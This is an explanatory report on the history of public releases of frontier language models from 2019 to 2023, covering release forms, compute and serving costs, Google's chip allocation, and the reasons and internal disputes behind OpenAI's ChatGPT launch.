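# Which AI developers released frontier language models to the public first, and why

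## What counts as releasing a frontier language model to the public, and who did so first?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Which developer released one first depends a good deal on what counts as a release. Since 2019, some companies and research groups have published only a paper about their model, some have published the model itself, and some have put up a web page where anyone could type a question. The web page that reached the general public at scale was ChatGPT, a chatbot opened on 30 November 2022 by OpenAI, a San Francisco company that began as a non-profit laboratory. Google had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA eighteen months before that, and had described an earlier one, Meena, in January 2020.

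### How a language model is made and run

A language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each word in a given context. During training, the developer's computers set these numbers by having the model predict the next word in a passage of text, comparing the prediction with the actual word, and adjusting the parameters slightly to make the actual word more likely. They repeat this an enormous number of times. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages.

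A developer pays to train a model once, but pays to run it for users with every reply. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Google's launch announcement for its chatbot, describe the model as a "prediction engine" that selects one word at a time. The machines must work through the model's parameters again for each word, so a company that can afford to train a model cannot necessarily afford to offer it to millions of people.

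A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore add a second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes as further training towards the outputs that human raters prefer. For ChatGPT, according to OpenAI (2022), people first wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate program that scores replies roughly as the trainers would, and adjusted the chatbot to earn higher scores. It repeated this process several times.

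RLHF had the side effect of making ChatGPT wordy, because trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough. But OpenAI also credited it with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful output, though the announcement gives no figures. Such reductions would matter to any developer worried about what strangers might get its model to write.

### The forms of release

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sorts five years of AI systems by how much of each one the developer released. She wrote it at Hugging Face, which hosts openly published models, after working on release policy at OpenAI. Her scale has six levels, from fully closed, through staged, hosted, API and downloadable access, to fully open. At most levels, the developer can also choose whether to restrict who gets access or open it to anyone.

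At the closed end, the developer publishes a paper or nothing. Solaiman's example is Gopher, a language model from Google's sister laboratory DeepMind, which outsiders could read about but not use. With hosted access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and gives people a simple page to type into, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. An API (application programming interface) also keeps the model on the developer's servers, but lets outside programmers send text to it from their own software and build products with it. In both cases, the developer can watch what users do and cut them off.

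In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it or remove its safety filters. The developer cannot undo the release. Stability AI, a British company, tried to start with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman reserves "fully open" for projects that also publish everything else, including the training data.

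In this report, a *frontier model* is one whose general capability was at or near the highest that any developer had reached at the time. A *public release* gives anyone access, free or paid, without the developer selecting users. A *restricted release* gives access only to users whom the developer or a government has selected. *Internal deployment* means that the developer uses the model itself, before or instead of giving outsiders access.

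Waiting lists are hard to classify because some restrict access much more than others. A release is restricted if the company reads each application and asks what the applicant wants to build, but it is close to public if everyone gets in after a few days. The dates below treat a model as publicly released only once its developer dropped the waiting list. This choice makes Google's date seven weeks later and OpenAI's date for GPT-3 well over a year later.

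### Two early models of how to release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model, publishing only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, and it called its decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, nine months after the announcement (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

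OpenAI staged the release so that each step would teach it something about the next. It gave the larger versions to four research partners under a legal agreement and watched public forums for signs of abuse. Researchers at Cornell University, one of the partners, asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, found cause for worry when it retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. On the forums, OpenAI found people discussing misuse but nobody writing code for it.

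Critics objected from the start. The online magazine The Gradient published an appeal to OpenAI to release the model. It also published a defence of the decision to withhold it, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to generate. The nine months did not really settle the dispute. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse, but for most of that time the public did not have the version it worried about, and the company admitted that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. OpenAI also could not control when others released similar models. Students at Brown University rebuilt a model like GPT-2 and published it, partly to show that they could. By the time OpenAI released the full version, other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it finished the plan mainly to give the field a complete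 test case.

OpenAI took a different route with GPT-3, describing the model in a paper in May 2020 and opening an API on 11 June. *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), published by The Next Web, reported that the API was in a free two-month private beta. People applied for access, and OpenAI chose among them. Before an application built on GPT-3 could go live, OpenAI reviewed how open-ended and risky it was and who would use it.

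OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights this time. Selling access would help pay for research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used them. And an API let the company respond to misuse and widen access gradually, whereas it could not control an open model after release. Keeping the weights private served the commercial and safety purposes equally well, so the decision alone does not show which mattered more to OpenAI.

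OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access by 22 September 2020, the day it announced a licence for Microsoft to use GPT-3 in its own products. The waiting list lasted until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) let developers in supported countries sign up and start at once. It attributed the change to better safeguards, including a free content filter and a series of models that followed instructions more closely. An account included the "Playground", a page for trying out the models. So a year before ChatGPT, anyone in a supported country who registered as a developer could type a request to GPT-3 and read the reply. OpenAI reported that its platform had tens of thousands of users.

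Later releases mostly followed one of these two patterns. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and BigScience, an international group of more than a thousand researchers, published weights in 2022. OpenAI kept offering access that it could revoke, including through ChatGPT, which was much easier to use than the API.

### The record from 2019 to 2023

Google's record begins with Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on social media conversations. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) presented it on 28 January 2020. Google paid crowd workers to chat with Meena and several rival chatbots, about 100 conversations each, and to mark whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what had come before. For example, "That's nice" makes sense after almost any remark but isn't specific to it. Averaged over both criteria, Meena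 scored 79% and humans scored 86%. This is decent evidence that the model could hold a conversation in early 2020, though Google designed the measure, which does not cover whether replies were true or harmless. Google did not offer a public demonstration, citing safety and bias.

LaMDA came next, on 18 May 2021, going by the date of The Next Web's report (2021). In *LaMDA*, Google described a model trained on dialogue and promised more soon. Outsiders first got to use it fifteen months later, on 25 August 2022, when Google began admitting small groups of people in the United States to an app with a few set activities (SiliconANGLE, *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app*, 2022). Bard, the full chatbot, opened in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, with a waiting list. Google dropped the list on 10 May and extended the service to 180 countries and territories,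 though none was in the European Union, as The Next Web noted in *Google releases Bard to the world* (2023).

In a news note written on 30 November 2022, the software company Weights & Biases reported that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a free research preview. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023, the day Guzman (2023) published *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use the model that day, while programmers had to join a waiting list for the API.

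The table lists these with the other models of the period. The months for Jurassic-1, OPT, BLOOM, Character.AI, Bing Chat, Claude and Ernie Bot are those generally reported, and are less reliable than dates from a launch announcement.

| Model | Developer | First evidence that it worked inside | First outside access | First public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 14 February 2019, announcement | 14 February 2019, smallest version | November 2019, full model, open weights |
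| Meena | Google | 28 January 2020, research post | None | None |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020, paper | 11 June 2020, API by application | 18 November 2021, open API |
| LaMDA | Google | 18 May 2021, demonstration | 25 August 2022, small groups in the US | None under its own name (see Bard) |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021, launch | August 2021 | August 2021, open API |
| OPT | Meta | May 2022, paper | May 2022, largest version on request | May 2022, smaller versions, open weights |
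| BLOOM | BigScience | Spring 2022, training in public view | July 2022 | July 2022, open weights |
| Character.AI | Character.AI | No dated record | September 2022 | September 2022, chatbot |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Early 2022, underlying model trained | 30 November 2022 | 30 November 2022, chatbot |
| Bing Chat | Microsoft | February 2023, launch | February 2023, waiting list | May 2023, waiting list dropped |
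| Claude | Anthropic | Summer 2022, first version trained | By early 2023, selected partners | July 2023, Anthropic's own chatbot site |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | August 2022, training finished | February 2023, inside Bing Chat | 14 March 2023, paid chatbot |
| Bard | Google | 18 May 2021, as LaMDA | 21 March 2023, waiting list | 10 May 2023, on a newer model |
| Ernie Bot | Baidu | February 2023, company statement | March 2023, by invitation | August 2023, after state approval |

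Which developer was first depends on what counts as a public release. OpenAI was the first to publish the weights of a leading model, GPT-2, if GPT-2 was still near the frontier by November 2019. It was also the first to offer an API for a model of GPT-3's class, but that API had a waiting list for seventeen months. During that time AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, opened Jurassic-1, a model of about the same size, to anyone who signed up. If "public" means access without a waiting list, AI21 was first by three months. BLOOM was the first model of that size whose full weights anyone could download, since Meta provided the largest OPT only on request. Character.AI, a start-up founded by two of the engineers behind LaMDA, opened a chatbot to everyone about ten weeks before ChatGPT was released.

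It is also unclear whether ChatGPT was a frontier release. OpenAI built it on a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022, and GPT-4 finished training that August. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, its considerably stronger model had been finished for about three months. ChatGPT qualifies if a model only has to be "at or near" the frontier, but GPT-4 is the safer choice for the first release that let ordinary people buy access to the best model its maker had announced. ChatGPT was new mostly because it was offered on a free web page that required no application or programming.

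### How long the models waited

The release lag is the time between a developer having a working model internally and the public being able to use it. The end of the lag is usually easy to date, but the start is harder because companies seldom publish when a model first worked.

The end of training is best documented for GPT-4. OpenAI says the model finished training in August 2022, and released it on 14 March 2023, between six and a half and seven and a half months later. OpenAI said it spent six months of this making the model more accurate and harder to misuse, so at least part of the lag was work on the product. The release could also be dated to February 2023, when people on Bing's waiting list began using GPT-4 through Bing Chat. Microsoft confirmed on the day GPT-4 launched that Bing Chat had been running on it all along.

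The lag for ChatGPT is less certain. Its underlying model finished training in "early 2022", which could mean any time from January to March, so the model was between eight and eleven months old when ChatGPT was released on 30 November. The chatbot itself was younger because it was then trained on conversations, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement how much younger.

LaMDA's lag runs from 18 May 2021 to 21 March 2023, which is 22 months. This is a minimum, because LaMDA must have worked before Google could demonstrate it on stage. If LaMDA is counted as a continuation of Meena, the lag starts in January 2020 and is nearly 38 months. The end date is uncertain too. Bard first ran on what Hsiao and Collins called a "lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA", so the public got a smaller version of the model Google had been working on. By the time Google dropped the waiting list, it had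 moved Bard to PaLM 2, a newer and more capable model, so strictly speaking LaMDA never had a public release.

These figures do not all measure the same thing. GPT-4's 7 months are counted from the end of training and LaMDA's 22 from its first public showing, so comparing them directly understates the difference. Counted from the first showing, GPT-4's lag is zero, because OpenAI announced and released it on the same day. LaMDA's lag would be longer than 22 months if counted from the end of training, though the exact length is unknown. The comparison does not show whether the LaMDA of May 2021 was ready for the public. Google wrote at the time that it was still looking for ways to keep the model's answers factually correct, and a model that impresses in a demonstration may still need a lot of work before release.

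Google's head start was also narrower than people sometimes claim. As far as the public record goes, OpenAI was at least level in general-purpose text models. GPT-3 appeared a year before Google announced LaMDA, and it was far larger than Google's earlier chatbot, Meena. Google's lead was in conversation, where Meena scored close to humans on Google's own test almost three years before ChatGPT. Google researchers had also invented the Transformer, the design that both GPT-3 and LaMDA use, in 2017. Yet OpenAI released the first public chatbot to reach a mass audience, and Google's own had a waiting list when it appeared.

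## Which developers had the computing power to go first?

Computing power is the most obvious explanation for who released first, because few organisations could afford enough of it to build a model like GPT-3. A developer needs it to train the model and then to run it for users. Somebody must also have the authority to move chips from other projects to a single model. Google had plenty of chips, so in its case the dispute is mostly about that authority.

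### Training a model like GPT-3

Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. For a model like GPT-3, a simple rule gives the approximate total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token in the training text, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to six. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so:

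6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, uses the same method but gives a slightly lower total of 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations, because the exact number of parameters is slightly lower. The method leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, but according to the paper this typically adds less than 10%. GPT-2 had needed roughly a hundredth as much compute.

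OpenAI did not publish the cost of training GPT-3. Outside estimates put the final run at about $12 million, plausibly between $5 million and $33 million. Estimates for the whole project, including failed runs and preliminary experiments, centre on $49 million but range from $15 million to $130 million, so they indicate only the order of magnitude. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had tried to remove the questions they would later test GPT-3 on from its training text, but then found that a bug had left some in. Retraining would have cost too much, so they kept the model and estimated the effect of the error.

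### The developers that matched GPT-3

By September 2022, about a dozen other models of roughly GPT-3's class existed. DeepMind was the fastest, finishing Gopher's training in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but it published nothing about the model for another year. Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced HyperClova twelve months after the GPT-3 paper, and AI21 Labs announced Jurassic-1 after fifteen. A joint project of Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia followed in late 2021, as did models from the Chinese companies Inspur and Baidu. Google's PaLM and Meta's OPT appeared in April and May 2022, about two years after GPT-3, and BLOOM and a model from Tsinghua University in Beijing came out that summer. Some of these models fit in GPT-3's class only loosely. Estimates of HyperClova's training compute, for instance, differ by a factor of ten.

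Most of the developers were large technology companies, and the others relied on outside funding or computing time. AI21 had reportedly raised $34.5 million by the time it announced its model. French state agencies gave BigScience computing time worth about $3.4 million, and a start-up called Zhipu.AI paid for Tsinghua's. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 on chips that a cloud company lent it for free. By February 2022 the collective had trained a 20-billion-parameter model with less than a third of GPT-3's compute, but it performed worse than GPT-3. No university, volunteer group or very small company is publicly known to have matched GPT-3 with its own resources in those two years.

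The price of training these models fell quickly. Meta's final training run for OPT, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of the estimate for the original. This was mainly because Meta used Nvidia's A100 chip, which could do this work up to six times as efficiently as the older V100s that OpenAI had used. Meta's core team was also smaller, with about 11 people compared with about 25 for GPT-3.

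Training at this scale is difficult even for a team that has the chips, so skilled engineers can make a budget go further. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, the model and the running data needed to train it took up 2.5 tebibytes of memory. Each core of the chips DeepMind used held 16 gibibytes, so the engineers had to split the model across many chips and keep them all busy. Others later published free software for doing this, and the developers of Jurassic-1, OPT and BLOOM all used it.

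By a rough calculation, a team with $1 million to spend on compute in 2022 could have replicated GPT-3 only if it ran its chips at about half their theoretical speed and spent no more on experiments than on the final run. Only the best laboratories worked that efficiently. With $10 million, a less experienced team could have done it while running its chips at 30% of their theoretical speed and spending four-fifths of the budget on experiments. Skill could reduce the cost of compute but not eliminate it, so compute looks like a bigger barrier than skill.

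But compute does not explain the order in which the rich developers released their models. Google took much longer than DeepMind, although they shared a parent company and used the same kind of chip. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, has said that DeepMind began scaling up its language models soon after he joined from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 gave it a further push. Google seems to have paid less attention to scale until later. OpenAI's publicity for GPT-3 probably sped up several of the other developers too, by showing that a very large model was worth paying for.

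### Serving it to the public

Writing a reply requires no backward pass, so serving takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Suppose that a model of GPT-3's size has one million users a day, and that each of them gets ten replies of 300 tokens:

- Tokens per day: 1 million × 10 × 300 = 3 billion
- FLOP per token: 2 × 175 billion = 3.5 × 10¹¹
- FLOP per day: about 1.05 × 10²¹

An A100 can in theory perform 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. At 30% of that speed, it performs about 8.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day, so the service needs about 130 chips. With 100 million users, the service needs about 13,000.

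Assuming a chip rents for $3 an hour, the smaller service costs about $9,400 a day and the larger one about $940,000. Plenty of start-ups could have paid for the smaller service, but very few companies could have run the larger one, let alone for free. Even in August 2023, Patel and Nishball could name only a handful of firms with more than 20,000 A100s or their successors, H100s, in their chip-industry newsletter article *Google Gemini Eats The World*.

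The balance between training and serving compute also changes with the number of users. With a million users a day, the service would take 300 days to use as much compute as GPT-3's final training run, compared with three days for 100 million users.

The real number of chips could be several times higher or lower. The calculation leaves out reading users' prompts, and it spreads demand evenly over the day, but a real service needs enough chips for its busiest hour. Running at 30% may also be optimistic, because a chip that writes one token at a time spends much of that time waiting for parameters from memory. At 10%, the two services would need 390 and 39,000 chips.

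OpenAI did not disclose the size of the first ChatGPT model, which may have been much smaller than GPT-3. In March 2022, DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. A model with about 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3, according to DeepMind's formula, if it had enough training text. Serving such a model to 100 million users would take about 1,100 chips, compared with 13,000 for GPT-3.

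Developers knew from the start that large models would be hard to serve. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" called models of GPT-3's size expensive and inconvenient to run, and suggested training smaller models to imitate them. The expense was in having enough chips, not in electricity, which the paper estimated at only a few cents for 100 pages of text. Google also economised on computing power when it opened Bard, using a lighter version of LaMDA.

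### How OpenAI got its chips

OpenAI was a small laboratory that got its computing power through an agreement with Microsoft. The most official account of the terms comes from Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA ended its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* in March 2025, deciding that the partnership did not qualify for investigation as a merger.

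The text of that decision lists Microsoft's investments in OpenAI as $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) gives a total of about $13 billion through early 2023, which leaves roughly $2 billion for 2021. The partnership also covered joint work on AI supercomputers, according to the CMA summary, and Microsoft became the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with computing power from Microsoft. The highest estimate of that whole project's cost, $130 million, is 13% of Microsoft's first investment.

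Microsoft's third investment in OpenAI, of $10 billion, came about two months after ChatGPT opened, so it cannot explain why OpenAI was able to release first. OpenAI launched with whatever the 2019 and 2021 agreements had given it, and its supply of chips was limited. The third investment mattered more after the launch. ChatGPT had gained more than a million users within days of opening, and Fortune (2023) described OpenAI as needing both Microsoft's funding and its cloud.

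OpenAI's models helped it get its first investment from Microsoft. David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI at the time, has described flying to Seattle with its chief executive, Sam Altman, for the final meeting before the investment. Luan demonstrated a slightly larger version of GPT-2 and then had to let Microsoft's executives type in whatever they liked.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that "no one else was willing" to take the risk of investing in OpenAI in 2019. Windows Central's *Microsoft made $30 billion from OpenAI in 2 years* adds that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had opposed the investment because of OpenAI's non-profit structure. Nadella's testimony is weak evidence that OpenAI had no other offers, because he gave it seven years later in a lawsuit against Microsoft, and it suited the company to present the investment as brave.

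The exclusive arrangement also limited OpenAI, which could not simply go to another cloud company when it ran short of computing power. Neowin's *Microsoft-OpenAI partnership passes UK regulatory scrutiny* reported that OpenAI gained the right to build more capacity of its own only in early 2025, and that even then Microsoft kept a right of first refusal.

### Why Google's chips did not go to one model

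Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and links them into large groups called pods. In 2023, Patel and Nishball called Google the most compute-rich firm in the world. If chips alone had determined who went first, Google would probably have built a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did.

Luan thinks Google did not go first because of how Google Brain, one of its main AI research groups, divided up its chips. He had left OpenAI for Google, where he led work on large language models for about a year and helped to run Brain. In a 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he said that Brain used an internal "credit marketplace". Researchers received credits and spent them on chip time, at prices that rose and fell with demand. Anyone who wanted to train a very large model had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work.

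Luan thinks a research leader's job is to move people and chips towards the few ideas that are working, and he said nobody at Google did this. While OpenAI was training GPT-3, he worried constantly that Google would build a similar model first. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, was already talking about models with a trillion parameters. Luan believes Google would have "destroyed" OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its TPUs.

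According to Patel and Nishball, Shazeer wrote an internal memo after Google built Meena, predicting that language models would come to use most of the world's computing power. They say decision-makers mostly ignored the memo or even laughed at it. This account is second-hand, but it fits with Luan's view that Google's researchers wanted to build larger models and could not get the chips.

Luan had a stake in this account, though. He helped run the team that won, and by 2024 he was presenting his own AI start-up, Adept, as a company with a single focus. Google's training record also shows that its researchers could get chips for a large model, at least by 2021. In its January 2022 paper on LaMDA, Google reported training the largest version on 1,024 TPUs for 57.7 days, using 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP, and noted that this was more than GPT-3 had used. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022)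 gives a higher figure for LaMDA, 5.54 × 10²³ FLOP. The table compares GPT-3 with the models that Google and DeepMind trained.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | First made known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1 | May 2020 |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 3.55 or 5.54 × 10²³ | 1.1 or 1.8 | May 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 5.46 × 10²³ | 1.7 | December 2021 |
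| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 5.63 × 10²³ | 1.8 | March 2022 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 | April 2022 |

At the speed Google reported for LaMDA, the same 1,024 chips could have done GPT-3's final training run in about 51 days. Preliminary experiments would have needed additional compute, perhaps twice as much as the final run, but the project would still have needed far fewer than half of Google's TPUs. DeepMind used four pods of about that size for Gopher, according to *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024), a survey of how developers train large models. Google trained PaLM on two pods of a newer type, with 3,072 chips each. The credit system may have prevented some projects in 2019 and 2020, but it did not prevent PaLM, which took eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

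Luan's account is therefore most useful for explaining why OpenAI trained a very large model first. A laboratory willing to commit most of its chips to one project could plausibly beat a richer one that divided its chips among many. The account is less helpful for explaining the release of a chatbot, because Google had a working LaMDA well before ChatGPT, and by then its developers no longer had to win an auction for chips to train it.

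### What a shortage of chips can explain

Universities, volunteer groups and most small companies could not train a model of GPT-3's class unless somebody else paid for the computing power. Well-funded start-ups were less limited. AI21 trained such a model and opened it to programmers, and Character.AI opened a public chatbot before OpenAI did, but neither could easily have served 100 million people for free. Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Baidu had all trained or helped to train a large model before ChatGPT came out, and they or their parent companies ran large data centres.

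Google may still have had enough chips to train LaMDA but not enough to offer it to everyone who used its search engine. That would be a good reason to avoid a worldwide launch, but a weaker reason to have no public release at all, because a company short of chips can cap the number of messages or let people in gradually. OpenAI had done this with GPT-3, and a lack of compute is one possible reason Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

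A small public release of LaMDA would not have taken many chips. On the same assumptions as before, serving the 137-billion-parameter model to a million people a day would have needed about 260 TPUs of the kind Google trained it on, a quarter of the number it used for training. The actual number would have been some multiple of that, because LaMDA drafted several candidate replies to each message and chose among them. Google could have reduced the number of chips needed by admitting fewer people, as it did in its August 2022 trial. But it also limited what people in the trial could talk about, which a shortage of chips would not explain.

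## Why did OpenAI release ChatGPT in November 2022?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when it had few chips to spare and had finished GPT-4 but not released it. The chatbot was built on the older GPT-3.5 and had not impressed OpenAI's own staff. The company said it wanted to learn from users, while journalists who spoke to its employees reported that its leaders feared a rival would launch a chatbot first. Good evidence supports both motives, but the fear of a rival explains the timing better.

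### From shelved project to launch

According to Kahn's Fortune feature *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023), a team at OpenAI started building the chatbot in early 2022. GPT-3 often failed to produce what a user wanted, and the team thought reinforcement learning could fix this. Conversation suited the method because people's replies gave constant feedback on how well the model was doing. The chat format was a way to improve the model before anyone considered it a product.

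Beta testers were not sure what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data to train them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn in January 2023 that releasing the general chatbot was almost a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt, and that he had doubted it would work. Forbes reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the autumn and returned to it in November, after the specialised versions had failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI tools (quoted in Willison, 2025).

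Much of OpenAI was busy with GPT-4 when, in mid-November, an executive gave staff two weeks to release "Chat with GPT-3.5" free to the public. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* that the order confused some employees, who had been working towards GPT-4 all year.

OpenAI's executives had also been unsure whether to release the chatbot. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC about a year later that they had spent an entire meeting on the question. OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day* summarises the interview. Lightcap placed the meeting "weeks before" the launch, so it presumably came before the order to staff. He said OpenAI had a limited number of chips and saw itself mainly as a company that made tools for developers and businesses. Some executives doubted that a chatbot was worth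 their time. Altman favoured "just trying it" because he thought there was something important and personal about exchanging text with a model.

Lightcap was speaking after ChatGPT became a huge success and just after Altman survived an attempt to remove him, so a story about Altman's good instincts suited the company. But the doubts Lightcap described match what Brockman said within two months of the launch. The worry about chips also proved reasonable, since engineers had to take computing power from other projects once users arrived.

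### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November with a blog post and a short thread of tweets in which Altman called it an "early demo" and "very much a research release". Internally, the company called it a "low-key research preview". Managers told staff not to present it as a product launch, and some employees were nervous about rushing out something unfinished, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, an excerpt from an article on the chatbot's third anniversary.

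Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic a year later (quoted in Willison, 2023). Some who knew about it bet on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and more than a million people used it within five days. Roose's sources said it had over 30 million users after two months. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a blog post named after Roose's column, Willison considers this figure more reliable than the often-repeated 100 million, which came from a company that estimates web traffic.

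OpenAI's staff had reasons for their low expectations of ChatGPT. Liam Fedus, one of its developers, recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that it "couldn't even do arithmetic". It also made things up. GPT-3 had been available for two years without causing a similar reaction, although few people outside programming had tried it.

The early and late accounts of what OpenAI expected agree fairly well, although people may exaggerate their surprise at a success. Altman said in January 2023 that he had expected about a tenth of the attention. A tenth of a million users is 100,000, the same as the highest bet. John Schulman, another of the developers, had expected the chatbot to gain a following, but not to become popular with the general public. So OpenAI's leaders probably hoped for a modest success among people already interested in AI, and any explanation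 of the release has to fit with that.

### What the board knew

Two former members of OpenAI's non-profit board, which was supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit, have said the board had no notice of the launch. One of them, Helen Toner, said on a podcast in May 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," according to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She must have meant the directors outside management, because Altman and Brockman were also on the board.

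Toner repeated the claim under oath in Musk v. OpenAI, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. In recorded testimony played in court on 6 May 2026, she said she had learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter, according to the courtroom report *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She said she had not been surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" that OpenAI had done something so big without telling the directors. This was the first concern about Altman that Zilis raised inside the company.

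Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) presents Zilis's remark as a sign of turmoil while OpenAI was preparing the release. That cannot be right if the directors only heard about ChatGPT after it was released. In Robertson and colleagues' version, Zilis objected to the lack of notice. This fits Toner's testimony, so the board probably complained after the launch and did not try to stop it.

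Both witnesses had reasons to be hostile. Toner had voted to remove Altman in 2023. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, and some of her answers in court differed from those in her deposition. But they agree on the main point, and Toner had made her claim publicly two years before the trial. Asked in court whether he had misled people in business, Altman replied "I do not think so", DW reported, but this general denial does not address their claim. The judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but those claims were about OpenAI's turn to profit, not the launch.

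The lack of notice is weak evidence of why OpenAI released ChatGPT. Altman may have thought a preview of an older model was too minor to mention, or he may have preferred not to be supervised, as Toner believed. The first explanation is a little harder to believe because the executives had spent a whole meeting on the question.

### The rumour about Anthropic

Hao reported that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, was working on a chatbot, and that they hurried to release their own first. The anniversary article excerpted by Briefly also says that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market, but adds that he wanted to see how ordinary people would use the technology.

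Hao reported OpenAI's fear of a rival a year after the launch, but an earlier column by Roose also supports it. The column came out on 3 February 2023, nine weeks after the launch, and Willison took from it that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. Hao and Roose both relied on anonymous insiders, some of whom may have been the same people. However, Roose's sources spoke before the attempt to remove Altman gave OpenAI's staff new reasons to criticise or defend him.

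The rumour was partly true. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude that summer but decided not to release it in 2022, so OpenAI was racing to beat a launch that was not imminent. Beating Anthropic would not have made OpenAI's chatbot the first public one of its kind either, because Character.AI had opened one in September.

Of the proposed motives, only a rival's rumoured plans explain the two-week deadline. OpenAI could have learned from users just as well in January, and the failure of its expert chatbots did not make releasing the general one urgent. Brockman's account is compatible with the rumour, because he explained why OpenAI still had an unused chatbot, not why it suddenly wanted to release it.

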